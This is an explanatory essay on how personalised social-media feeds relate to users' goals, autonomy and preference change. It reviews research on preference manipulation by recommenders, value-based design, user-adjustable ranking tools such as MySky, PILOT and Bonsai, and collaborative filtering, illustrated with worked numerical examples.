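Suppose Ana's ability is 1. Turning off the lights has a difficulty of −1, so she has an 88% chance of doing it. Buying an efficient washing machine has a difficulty of 3, so she has a 12% chance of doing that. She has a 50% chance of taking an action with a difficulty of 1. A system that only predicted her behaviour would recommend turning off the lights, which she probably does already. To serve her goal of saving energy, a system can instead suggest the action she has a 50% chance of taking, which is within her reach but may be new to her.

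Ekstrand and Willemsen propose that designers ask people what they want help with before building a system. Designers might also let users choose between algorithms. They would feed users' stated goals into the recommendations, and use surveys and interviews alongside A/B tests to learn why people acted as they did. For Ana, this could mean asking what she wants from the feed at night, storing "stop by midnight" as a goal, and later asking whether the feed helped. Ekstrand and Willemsen don't say how an algorithm should represent such a goal, and they list this as an open research question.

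### How recommendations can weaken or support autonomy

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that philosophers disagree about what autonomy is. Internalists, including Frankfurt, hold that people are autonomous when they act on motives they recognise as their own, while externalists hold that people are autonomous when they can grasp good reasons and act on them. The difference would matter if Ben's late nights left him too tired to drive safely. He endorses the habit, which is enough for an internalist, but an externalist would also ask whether he had taken the danger into account.

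Bonicalzi and her colleagues see three threats from recommender systems. A system may manipulate people by exploiting their mental shortcuts. It may change their sense of who they are, for example by treating someone as a fan of one kind of music until they see themselves that way. It may also weaken their knowledge and critical thinking by spreading falsehoods or showing them too much of the same thing.

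Recommendations can also support autonomy by saving people from sorting through thousands of options and by directing them to trustworthy sources. A suggestion that someone would never have thought of does not in itself threaten their autonomy. Because people often misjudge their own tastes, a system may even give them a more accurate picture of themselves.

Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. But the conclusions people draw about themselves from recommendations can be wrong. In a hypothetical case, a progressive Muslim woman named Farah sees a lot of conservative religious content, which the system has picked because of her London neighbourhood. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and limits contact with her relatives to escape a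 side of herself that may not exist. Brown therefore wants systems to explain their recommendations as well as give users control. "People like you watched this" would not help Farah unless it also specified how those people were like her.

On these accounts, designers must examine how a system influences people as well as what it recommends. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish acting autonomously from the right to be treated as someone who can make their own decisions. A clickbait headline written to trick people violates that right even if experienced users recognise the trick, so a designer can't defend a manipulative feature by showing that it rarely works. Designers could also ask users whether the categories a system has put them in fit how they see themselves. Explaining the categories is harder, because an explanation that satisfies users may not describe what the algorithm did.

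### Building values into the design

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) takes a more practical approach. It defines values as what people "consider important in life" and lists about thirty that matter for recommender systems, including control, mental health, entertainment, privacy, accuracy and environmental sustainability. The 22 authors, who include Ekstrand and staff from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, drew the list from earlier compilations and a workshop that about 40 people signed up for. Almost all the participants were based in the United States, and the authors don't present the list as universal.

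A designer taking this approach would decide which values a system should serve, work out how to measure each one, and change the design to promote it. The designer would also need a way to resolve conflicts between values. For example, a platform that inferred from someone's behaviour that they might have a disease could warn them early, but it would invade their privacy. In Ana's case, entertainment conflicts with health. A company could ask a sample of users how they feel about their late-night viewing and lower the ranking of clips after midnight if many regret it.

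That change would help Ana but not Ben, who would lose clips he is glad to watch. Building values into a system can replace one set of objective weights for everyone with another, perhaps better, set. Some values on the list also belong to society more than to any one user, so a company could promote them without serving Ana's goals. If personalisation means serving endorsed goals, Ana's weights have to reflect her goals. Stray and colleagues include control and autonomy among their values, so their approach allows this, but it doesn't require it.

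### When a feed changes what people want

All these proposals rely on people's own judgement of what they want, which a feed can change. Suppose Ana stays up late every night for six months watching clips from her feed, many of them jokes that only boring people go to bed early. She stops minding the late nights and says in a survey that she is happy with her feed. Suppose instead that the feed introduced her to jazz, which she disliked at first but loves after six months, and she gives the same answer. Most people would welcome the second change and worry about the first. Her later satisfaction is the same in both cases, so by itself it can't show that the feed served her.

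Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse the problem with a simple model in which a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want this, so he rates the first one at −100, but once he believes in them he rates each one at +100. His ratings total 0 after two steps and 100 after three, while doing nothing scores 0. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, over three or more steps, will therefore convert him. Bob then approves of what the system shows him, although his original self would have objected at every step. The researchers show that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone can't settle whether the system should follow Bob's original preferences or his new ones.

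They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and find a flaw in each. Relying on people's final preferences leaves a system free to change those preferences. Relying on their initial preferences can trap people in them. If Bob starts out as a believer, the system should keep him one. This rule can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek's ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. A more cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as no intervention. In several of the examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

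### Attempts to measure and limit the change

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposed that companies estimate how a new system would change people's preferences before they release it. The researchers trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a different recommender. They compared the resulting preferences with the users' starting preferences and with the preferences the users would develop if the system recommended items at random. They called the changes under random recommendations "natural".

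They used the comparison to train a recommender that scores each item by three sets of preferences:

score = u · x + u₀ · x + uᵣ · x

Here x is the item's vector, u is the user's current preferences, u₀ is the starting preferences, and uᵣ is the preferences under random recommendations. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for clips and the second for documentaries. Ana started at (0.2, 0.8), would be at (0.3, 0.7) under random recommendations, and is now at (0.9, 0.1). By her current preferences alone, a clip at (1, 0) scores 0.9 and a documentary at (0, 1) scores 0.1. With all three terms, the clip scores 1.4 and the documentary 1.6, so the documentary ranks first.

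The researchers tested the method on simulated users. The table shows total scores when the system had full access to how these users' preferences worked. The first column, engagement, measures how much users valued their choices at the time.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By starting preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
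| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' original tastes, its choices would have scored slightly negative. The third largely avoided this but had about 30% less engagement, a large loss for a company that depends on engagement. When the researchers trained both long-term systems on the model they had learned from data, the loss in engagement was about 14%.

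The simulation shows that a system can have an incentive to change people, and that designers can reduce the effect if they can estimate it. It doesn't show how often real feeds do this. The researchers deliberately designed the simulation so that changing users would benefit the system, and they noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that this method treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. In their example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A system that helped this person enjoy mushrooms would serve them by changing their starting preferences. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their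 own preferences. In their terms, Ana's clips are a guilty pleasure, because she likes them but wishes she didn't.

Two papers from 2025 look at what users can do for themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* and *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* model people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting. Both draw on the psychological idea that people return to a baseline after a temporary change, so consuming less recommended content should let their original preferences recover. This would give Ana some protection, but she would have to ignore the recommendations herself, at an hour when she finds it hard to stop.

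Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how AI systems, including recommenders, may change people. One limit is that people should not regret the result when they look back on it. That limit would be easy to satisfy by changing Ana until she regretted nothing, so Kanwal and Tran also limit the total amount of influence:

Σₜ d(pₜ, bₜ) ≤ B

Here pₜ is the person's expected preferences at time t with the system, bₜ is what those preferences would be under some alternative, d is the distance between the two, and B is the most influence the system may have. A separate limit applies to the change at each step. Under the paper's framework, systems should also avoid setting people's short-term wants against their longer-term values and making their factual beliefs less accurate. The framework has not yet been tested in experiments, and it does not specify how to measure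 d or set B.

### Who decides which want counts

A feed arguably treats Ana like a child if it withholds a clip she asks for at half past twelve because she once said she would rather sleep. Her wish to sleep is not obviously more her own than her wish to laugh after a hard day. Designers might also pass off their own tastes as her deeper goals. This danger is greater when they appeal to good reasons or to society's values. Kanwal and Tran, for example, accept that intervening against people's existing preferences may be necessary in cases such as addiction or discrimination.

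Defenders can reply that the goals have to be Ana's, and that she should agree to whatever the system does about them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. The screen-time experiment shows that many people will choose limits when they can. Ekstrand and Willemsen argue that every design contains values, and that the question is whose values they are. The usual feed isn't neutral either, since a designer who ranks by watch time has also decided which of Ana's wants to serve.

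This answers the charge that designers are imposing their own goals, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between what Ana wants in the evening and what she wants after midnight. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger. The assistant must either override what she wants now or ignore her earlier instruction. One compromise would be to let people change a limit at any time, but have the change take effect the next day. Ana could then drop her midnight limit for good, but if she did so at half past twelve, the limit would still apply that night.

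### Whether asking people works

Asking takes people's time, and many don't respond. Brown cites evidence that many users see no point in using the controls that platforms offer. The answers can also be unreliable. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the odds were identical. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that people often invent reasons for their choices afterwards. A question can even create the preference it's meant to measure. Brown imagines a lawyer who first realises that she would rather be a painter when a colleague asks whether she always wanted to practise law. Asking Ana whether she wishes she watched fewer clips might likewise create that wish.

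These are good reasons not to treat one survey answer as definitive, but they don't make watch time a better guide to what people endorse. A single question could distinguish Ana from Ben, while their viewing histories couldn't as long as they watched the same clips. The questions can also be easier to answer than "What do you want from life?" Ekstrand and Willemsen point out that people who don't know what they want can still react to a specific idea. Ashton and Franklin suggest telling a user that the system has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals and asking whether that is right. Brown replies that the evidence about unused controls comes from options such as "See fewer posts like this", and that people might respond differently to a system they could talk to.

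### Whether there is a neutral starting point

Bonicalzi and colleagues review decades of psychological research in which context, often trivial, affects what people choose. This challenges attempts to protect people's preferences from a feed, which seem to assume that people already had preferences of their own. Something also shaped Ana's belief that she should be asleep by midnight, perhaps her parents or articles about sleep. Even the random feed that Carroll and colleagues used as a stand-in for natural change would influence her.

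Whether a feed passes can depend on what we compare it with. Suppose we measure Ana's taste for clips from 0 to 1, and over three months with her feed it rises to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60. If it would have stayed at 0.30 with no feed, the differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, which add up to 0.50. If she would otherwise have seen an ordinary list of popular videos, and her taste would have risen to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.50, the differences add up to only 0.17. With a limit of 0.40 on the total, the feed fails the first comparison and passes the second. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right comparison depends on the setting, and suggest that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor.

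Defenders can answer that a preference can be a person's own even if outside influences shaped it. On internalist accounts, the person only has to endorse it. This answer works for Ana's views about sleep, but not if the feed also produced the endorsement. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could change people's meta-preferences and then satisfy them legitimately.

A better reply is to look at how the change happened. Ashton and Franklin note that people also have preferences about how they change, and usually welcome changes from their own exploration more than changes engineered by someone else. If Ana knew that her feed was introducing her to jazz and could have stopped it at any time, her later enjoyment is better evidence that it served her than if the feed had worn down her objections without her noticing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people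 can help friends whose preferences are changing, and usually do so acceptably, without a theory of which preferences should count. A designer could do something similar by recording what Ana said she wanted, showing her how her viewing has changed since then, and asking whether she is happy with the change.

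## The view that users should set the ranking rules themselves

Because it is hard to know what a person wants, some designers and researchers think a feed is personal only if the person can see and change the rules that order it. A company that predicts Ana's choices still decides how to use the predictions, and a designer who asks about her goals still decides which questions to ask and how much the answers count. They think Ana should decide where the posts in her feed come from, how much each kind of prediction counts, and what limits apply.

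The argument is partly about knowledge. Ana's goals change, conflict with each other, and depend on facts about her life that no platform records, so she is well placed to notice when a feed stops serving them. It is also about authority, which doesn't require her to be the best judge. A librarian might pick better books for Ana than she does, but most people would still think the choice was hers. By this standard, even a feed that suited her perfectly would not be fully her own if she couldn't find out why it suited her or change it when it no longer did.

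DiResta and Kramer (2026) apply this argument to the large platforms in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. Users can follow, mute, like and block, but they usually can't inspect or change the priorities behind the ranking. They can only "give the machine signals and hope it takes the hint". DiResta and Kramer also argue that no ranking algorithm is free of values. If so, leaving the settings to a company means accepting the company's values.

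### Control over topics and control over the objective

The controls large platforms offer often concern subject matter. Meta, for example, lets users opt in or out of topics, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). The newsletter platform Substack has gone a little further, announcing dials for seeing more or less video, muting keywords and prioritising long articles in *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (2026).

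These dials let users adjust the feed's content and format, but Substack sets its purpose. The company writes that it built the feed to lead people to work they will stick with and, ideally, pay for, rather than to maximise scrolling time. Ana might share that aim, or she might just want to keep up with her friends.

In the earlier example of posts A and B, Ana was more likely to finish A, but B ranked first because comments had a weight of 10. Suppose both posts are about football. If Ana asks for less football and the system halves the score of every football post, A falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and B from 0.90 to 0.45, so B still comes first. To put A ahead, she has to lower the weight on comments to below 5, which a topic control doesn't let her do.

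Someone who is just tired of football needs only a topic control. But with topic controls, the company still decides what makes one football post better than another. Under the user-control view, Ana would make that decision.

### Choosing a feed and building one

People can also gain some control by switching to a feed with different rules. Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, introduced custom feeds in July 2023 and called the idea "algorithmic choice". Outside developers write feeds, and users subscribe to the ones they like. *MySky*, an article on the website of AT Protocol, the open technology Bluesky runs on, puts the number of feeds in the thousands.

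Such a feed can be cheap to run. Willison (2026) describes one that a developer known as spacecowboy runs from a gaming PC in a living room for $30 a month. The feed uses a form of collaborative filtering based on likes.

Subscribers to this feed have chosen who sets the ranking rules but haven't set any themselves. They still benefit from being able to switch to a rival feed without leaving the network. But a subscriber who likes everything about a feed except how it treats old posts has to put up with that, ask the developer to change it, or go elsewhere.

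Building a feed would give her more say, but it takes more skill. The Letter Two's *Bluesky Thinks AI Can Fix What Platforms Broke on Social Media* (2026) notes that building one on Bluesky has largely required technical knowledge or picking sources by hand. Tools such as SkyFeed and Graze help, but *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) points out that their users have to translate a goal like "more thoughtful posts from climate policy experts" into lists, rules and filters, and keep adjusting them as their interests change.

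In *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (2019), Harambam and Makhortykh compared several kinds of control, four years before Bluesky's custom feeds. They showed a mock news site to 21 Dutch news readers in four focus groups. The site had a filter for the finished list, topic sliders next to a summary of the user's reading history, and a menu of six algorithms. One algorithm, the Explorer, favoured articles popular with readers unlike the user. Another, the Diplomat, offered news from the other ideological side.

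Many participants liked the menu because it took only one click, but they wanted to know how the algorithms worked. One complained, "They decide for me what is 'broad' news." The filter was the least popular control because it only rearranged a list the system had already drawn up.

The readers particularly valued controls that helped them pursue personal goals. One liked seeing their past reading next to their ambition to read more about art. Another wanted to check every three months how their interests had shifted. These are second-order desires in Frankfurt's sense, and the sliders offered a way to act on them. But the site's articles contained only placeholder text, so the groups were judging the idea of each control, not the news they would have seen with it.

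### How MySky works

MySky is a working feed on Bluesky that lets users change the ranking. Jonathan Stray, who led the 2024 paper on building human values into recommender systems, presented the feed in September 2026 with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University. It already had more than 60,000 daily users by the end of August. The feed was renamed from GreenEarth because most people thought it was about climate change (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*).

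A settings panel shows the usual three stages of gathering, ranking and adjusting. Four sliders control the mix of sources: accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics the user has liked before, and posts popular across the network. In one screenshot, they are set to 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Raising one lowers the others, so if the user increases the share from followed accounts to 50%, the other three fall by a total of 20 percentage points. Another slider sets how old posts in the feed can be, from a few hours to a week.

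MySky then scores each post for engagement and constructiveness. For engagement, a model predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on the post. For constructiveness, MySky uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise the constructiveness score, while generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*), though an angry post can still count as constructive.

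Each score has its own slider, and both start at 0.5. Suppose Ana's feed contains two posts about a new bike lane. Post A, in which someone mocks cyclists, scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness. Post B, in which a bus driver describes how the lane has changed her route, scores 0.5 for engagement and 0.7 for constructiveness. The table shows what happens when Ana moves only the constructiveness slider, assuming MySky multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

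| Weight on constructiveness | Post A (mocks cyclists) | Post B (bus driver) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | A |

In the last stage, MySky can penalise posts that repeat an author or a topic. Suppose the bus driver already has a post higher up, and the penalty cuts the score of her second post, B, by a third. B would then fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and rank below A even at the default settings. Ana could see that the penalty had moved B down by opening a panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?", which gives a post's source and the effect of each step of the calculation on its rank.

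MySky therefore lets Ana adjust the objective weights, which X keeps the same for everyone apart from its rule about mutuals. But one slider covers likes, shares and comments together, so she can't count likes and ignore comments. She also can't use the sliders to redefine "constructive". If she enjoys reasoned argument but finds personal stories tiresome, turning down constructiveness will demote both.

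Developers can go further because the code is open source. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) invites them to "steal our algorithm" and adapt it for their own platforms. But running the whole system independently costs thousands of dollars a month, so few individual users will do it.

### What small trials have found

Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, tested a more hands-on system called PILOT, also on Bluesky. Users choose which existing feeds to draw on, filter posts by keyword or author, and can give any keyword or author a weight. PILOT then orders the posts by

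priority = −log(2 + age) + W

where age is the post's age in hours and W is the total of the user's weights that apply to it. With natural logarithms, a one-hour-old post with no weight scores −1.10. A ten-hour-old post about jazz scores −2.48, so it ranks lower. If Ana gives "jazz" a weight of 1, the jazz post rises to −1.48, which is still too low to overtake. With a weight of 2 it reaches −0.48 and goes first.

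Seven people, recruited through university chat groups, tried PILOT in sessions of about an hour. Five rated their familiarity with programming highly, and all seven were confident with technology. All said PILOT gave them a greater sense of agency, and some said it made them think more critically about what they wanted in a feed.

Even in this group, two participants struggled to judge how large a weight should be. One of them and a third participant tried very high weights (50 and 10,000) to see what would happen. One participant couldn't find keywords that would catch political posts and demoted their authors instead. An hour-long interview can show whether people understand a control, but not whether they will still use it a month later.

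Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, studied control over the data. They built an interactive mock-up that looked like TikTok and interviewed 19 people as they used it. Users could set sliders for how much the feed should rely on demographics, searches, behaviour such as clicks and watch time, declared interests, and friends' activity. Another setting let them favour recent or long-term behaviour, and a diary showed how their actions had changed the recommendations. Ana could use such sliders to turn down watch time, which reflects her late nights, and turn up the topics she has deliberately followed.

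The features helped participants understand how their actions affected recommendations, and addressed their concerns about unwanted inferences and narrow feeds. But the researchers designed the mock-up to provoke discussion, and it only simulated a real app, so participants couldn't learn whether turning down watch time would have improved their feeds.

Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, ran a longer trial with a working recommender. For 53 days, 22 people in six countries received recommendations from a catalogue of 8,807 titles. The system used federated learning, which kept each person's viewing history on their own device. Each device trained a model on that history and sent only the updated model parameters to a server, with random noise added to hide the owner's tastes. The server averaged the updates from all the devices and sent back a shared model.

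Slokom and Bellogin let participants switch at any time between standard personalised ranking and a diversity-enhanced version with 60% genre-diverse titles and 40% personalised ones. Participants clicked on 65.37% of the standard recommendations and 62.07% of the diversity-enhanced ones. The researchers conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have a choice. The figures are weak evidence for this, because they measure how often people clicked in each mode, not which mode they chose.

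The gap could also be due to chance, and the paper reports no test of statistical significance. If each mode had supplied half of the trial's 1,867 recommendations and every click were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

The participants also changed their settings 248 times, an average of about 11 times each, and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5. This is the best evidence in these trials that people will keep using controls after the first hour, although a few enthusiasts could have made most of the changes.

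### Effort and the power of defaults

All these participants had agreed to take part in research on recommender systems, so they were probably more interested in controls than most users are. Figures for the general public are scarce. MySky's 60,000 daily users include everyone who reads the feed, and an unknown number of them may never have moved a slider. Willison put Bluesky's daily users at about a million in April 2026, so MySky reaches roughly 6% of them. Bluesky has promoted algorithmic choice for three years, but most of its users don't exercise that choice through MySky.

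Setting the rules takes work that users don't always want to do. Adam Wiggins, a Bluesky user who set out to build his own feed, writes that keeping filters up to date by hand is too much work because his interests drift. He wanted a feed that adapts as he uses it, like those on X or Spotify. One PILOT participant often used social media to relax and wouldn't want to deal with controls then. Readers in Harambam and Makhortykh's study said they might choose an algorithm on a Saturday afternoon but not on a weekday. One said that opening a menu every time was "one click too far".

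People may also not know what is possible. Choi and Chandrasekharan cite a study of Facebook by Hsu and colleagues, which found that people tend to leave settings alone when the options are confusing or the effects unclear. Some users wrongly assumed that a result was impossible and never looked for the control.

Better design can help with this. PILOT highlights authors and keywords in each post, so a user who sees an unwanted post can click on a word and demote it without leaving the feed. When participants changed their settings while browsing, they mainly used this method, and one said it made customising the feed enjoyable.

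Defenders of user control can also argue that the power to set ranking rules may be valuable even to people who rarely use it. Most people never change their bank, but they are better off because they could. If a default becomes bad enough, users can change it, and researchers can inspect an open system and warn other users.

These replies justify offering the controls, but the feed still isn't personal in the intended sense for someone who never uses them, because the designer has chosen how much weight each objective gets. On MySky, the designers gave engagement and constructiveness equal weight, partly because of their earlier work in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested alternative rankings on nearly 10,000 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. One of the most successful approaches raised posts that help people relate across differences and lowered toxic ones, which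 reduced hostility between political groups. This may be a better default than engagement alone, but it still reflects someone else's judgement about what a feed is for.

### Whether people would narrow their own feeds

Another worry is that people with full control will shut out anything unfamiliar or disagreeable. One of Harambam and Makhortykh's participants thought it could be dangerous to let people select only news from their own circles, because it would deepen polarisation. Another replied that choosing to enter a bubble is at least better than being pushed into one without knowing it.

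People used PILOT's controls both to narrow their feeds and to keep them varied. Two participants relied on filters that let in only posts with chosen keywords, and one of them recognised that this left less room for discovery. Another avoided filters for fear of missing something and used small weights instead. He felt PILOT gave him more variety than other platforms, which he said only offered posts similar to those he had already seen. Because sessions lasted one hour, the study couldn't show which habit would prevail over time.

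If Ana narrows her own feed with a filter, she can at least see the filter and remove it, which she can't do when her feed has narrowed because of her clicks. As far as her own interests go, this is a good answer to the worry that users will narrow their own feeds.

The case for user control is less convincing when a user's choices affect other people. DiResta and Kramer write that recommendation algorithms help determine who gets attention and what people come to see as important. If many users turned constructiveness down to zero, authors would have more reason to write posts like the one mocking cyclists, and people who had left their sliders alone would have to share a network with them. MySky gives constructiveness half the weight by default but lets anyone remove it. Someone who thinks a feed should serve society as well as the user might want a minimum that users can't change, which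 would be hard to reconcile with the user-control view.

### Handing the work to a language model

Language models can reduce the effort by letting people describe a feed in ordinary words. El Malki and colleagues built a system called Bonsai that works this way. Suppose Ana asks for news from her friends, jazz she hasn't heard before, and less outrage. A language model first turns her request into a list of possible sources and criteria for what to include and exclude. Bonsai collects posts from those sources, and a model scores each one against her criteria. Bonsai then orders the posts by the weight she gives to relevance, recency and popularity. Ana can inspect and edit the plan at every stage.

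Schwarz's *What happens when social media users take back control?* describes how 15 Bluesky users tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. They found new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts. The language model made it easy for beginners to start, but curating a feed still took more effort than participants were used to. Some found the work fulfilling, while others struggled with it. Participants also expected more from a feed they had specified themselves, and wanted to see how it worked before trusting it.

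Bluesky announced a similar app, Attie, in March 2026. Users describe the feed they want, and Attie builds it. The reception was cool, and MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* suggested that the app might not find an audience on Bluesky itself. MySky also plans to add a language model that scores posts against a user's description, which would let Ana replace the standard definition of "constructive" with her own.

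A model that ranks posts for Ana also has to interpret her requests. If she asks for "thoughtful" posts, the model has to judge which posts qualify, and she may not notice what it leaves out. Bonsai's editable criteria let her correct some mistakes, but only if she checks the criteria, which brings back part of the work she wanted to avoid. El Malki and colleagues note that cost, delay and safety problems have also kept such recommenders from wide use on the major platforms.

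Behaviour can fill some of the gaps. Attie draws on what people have liked and discussed as well as what they ask for, and the Bonsai participants' comments pointed towards mixing the feeds they had built with ordinary engagement-based ones. An agent could learn from Ana's likes which kinds of jazz she enjoys without treating her late-night viewing as a request for more clips. She would set the purpose and the agent would work out the details, provided she could see and overrule its inferences.

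Even an agent that followed Ana's instructions perfectly would need a rule for when she changes her mind. She could tell it to delay any change to her midnight limit until the next day, which would be consistent with the user-control view because she set the rule herself. But her control over the feed would then depend on the agent being able to refuse what she asked for that night.

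## The view that personalised feeds sort people into groups to raise totals

The views covered so far all assume that a well-designed feed could treat people as individuals. Some critics think that current feeds hardly do so at all. They make two claims, often together. The first is that a recommender system represents Ana only by her similarity to other people. The second is that the company tunes the system to raise a figure for the whole platform, such as watch time, so Ana matters only for what she adds to it.

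Either claim could be true without the other. A company could learn about Ana mainly from other people's behaviour and still aim to serve her. It could also know her in great detail and use that knowledge only to raise the total.

### Knowing people by resemblance

Lury and Day argue in *Algorithmic personalisation as a mode of individuation* that personalisation is "never about only one person". They focus on collaborative filtering, whose basic message to the user is "People like you like things like this".

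Lury and Day don't think these systems put people in fixed groups. A traditional marketer might place Ana among women in their thirties and assume she likes what those women like. Collaborative filtering doesn't need her age or sex, and each new rating or click can change who counts as similar to her. If she finishes a cooking video tonight, her closest matches tomorrow may be slightly different people. Ana is always in a group, but the group keeps changing. They conclude that personalisation also constrains who people can be, even when it seems to recognise them.

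John Cheney-Lippold's book *We Are Data* (2017) examines the categories that organisations build from data and use for profiling, which it calls "measurable types" (Gandy, 2018, *John Cheney-Lippold, We Are Data*). Cheney-Lippold puts these categories in quotation marks to distinguish, for example, a terrorist from a 'terrorist', someone whose data match a pattern. Membership in a category is often a matter of probability. A system might rate Ana as 70% likely to be a 'woman' this week and 60% next week, depending on what she clicks. Gandy sees the basic problem as a likely mismatch between these categories and the ones that people and their friends would use.

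In *Subjectivity, culture and the datafication of music*, Hesmondhalgh (2025) replies that such critics concentrate on how platforms define people and neglect what users do and experience. Schellewald (2024) provides some evidence about users' experience in *Discussing the Role of TikTok Sharing Practices in Everyday Social Life*, which draws on interviews with 30 young adults in the UK. The interviewees found the videos in their TikTok feeds very relatable and close to their interests, personalities and lives. They also sent friends videos that reminded them of each other.

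This shows that people can value a feed that learns about them by comparing them with others. It is weaker evidence that the feed describes them accurately, since content can feel personal without being tailored. The participants had also responded to an advertisement aimed at people interested in TikTok. A better test of the resemblance claim is whether a system that learns from many people predicts one person's choices worse than a system that learns only from that person.

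### When other people's data describe someone better

Suppose engineers want to estimate the chance that Ana will finish a jazz clip. She has seen two and finished neither, so her own record gives 0%. But two clips are very little evidence, and people with otherwise similar histories finish 60% of jazz clips. One way to combine the two is to treat the group's figure as if it were a few extra observations of Ana, here eight clips:

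estimate = (clips Ana finished + 8 × 0.60) / (clips Ana saw + 8)

This gives 4.8 / 10, or 48%. Once Ana has seen 40 jazz clips and finished four, the estimate falls to 8.8 / 48, or 18%, which is much closer to her own rate of 10%. The group's figure has most of the weight while Ana's record is short, and her own behaviour counts for more as the record grows. The more alike the people in the group are, the more extra observations the group's figure should count as.

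A system can therefore describe Ana better by learning from other people than by relying on her own sparse data alone. But this requires enough people like her, and a model with enough capacity to represent what they have in common. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026; first released in 2025) shows mathematically how a system can fail to represent a minority's tastes.

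Their argument starts from the table of users and items behind matrix factorisation. Picture 100 users and two films. Ninety users give a hit 5 points and a niche film 0, while the other ten do the reverse. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, which in this simple case is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings:

Hit: √(90 × 25) = 47.4

Niche film: √(10 × 25) = 15.8

Platforms can't collect every rating, so they can't learn every pattern. Fedorova and colleagues represent this with a limit, and the model loses any pattern below it. If the limit is 17, the model keeps the first pattern and loses the second. It then predicts 0 on both films for the ten users, and a system that falls back on popularity will show them the hit.

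These ten users have clear tastes and resemble each other perfectly, but they lose out because there are so few of them. The resemblance claim is therefore much more convincing for people with unusual tastes than for people with common ones.

### Private parameters and shared ones

One response is to give each user some parameters of their own. Training a whole model for everyone would be very expensive, so researchers often use adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a shared model. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, asked how much of a private adapter is actually personal. (LoRA is a common type of adapter.)

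They compared several designs on six language-model tasks, most with about 100 users. The table shows results for one classification task and one rating task.

| Design | What is individual | Classification accuracy | Average rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | Nothing | 47.0% | 0.221 |
| Shared model that also reads the user's history | The history | 55.2% | 0.216 |
| Private adapter | 4.19 million parameters | 61.9% | 0.181 |
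| Shared parts, combined for each user | The combination and eight numbers | 64.5% | 0.152 |

The private adapter did better than the shared model that read the user's history, which suggests that such a model can miss something particular to that user. But on a second classification task, the shared model with history did better, getting 81.7% right compared with 80.1% for the private adapter.

The researchers' own design was the best in the table. It has 32 shared components, each a small adjustment to the model. The user's history and the current request determine which four it uses and how much weight each gets. Eight more numbers, fitted to the user's history, correct for what the components miss. These numbers resemble the short vector that matrix factorisation gives each user.

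Sui and colleagues also found that different users' private adapters had much in common. A small set of adjustments learned from one group of users could reproduce between 54% and 68% of the changes in other users' private adapters, measured by their squared size, while a random set of the same size reproduced less than 1%. Training millions of private parameters for Ana would therefore mean relearning much of what the system had already learned from others.

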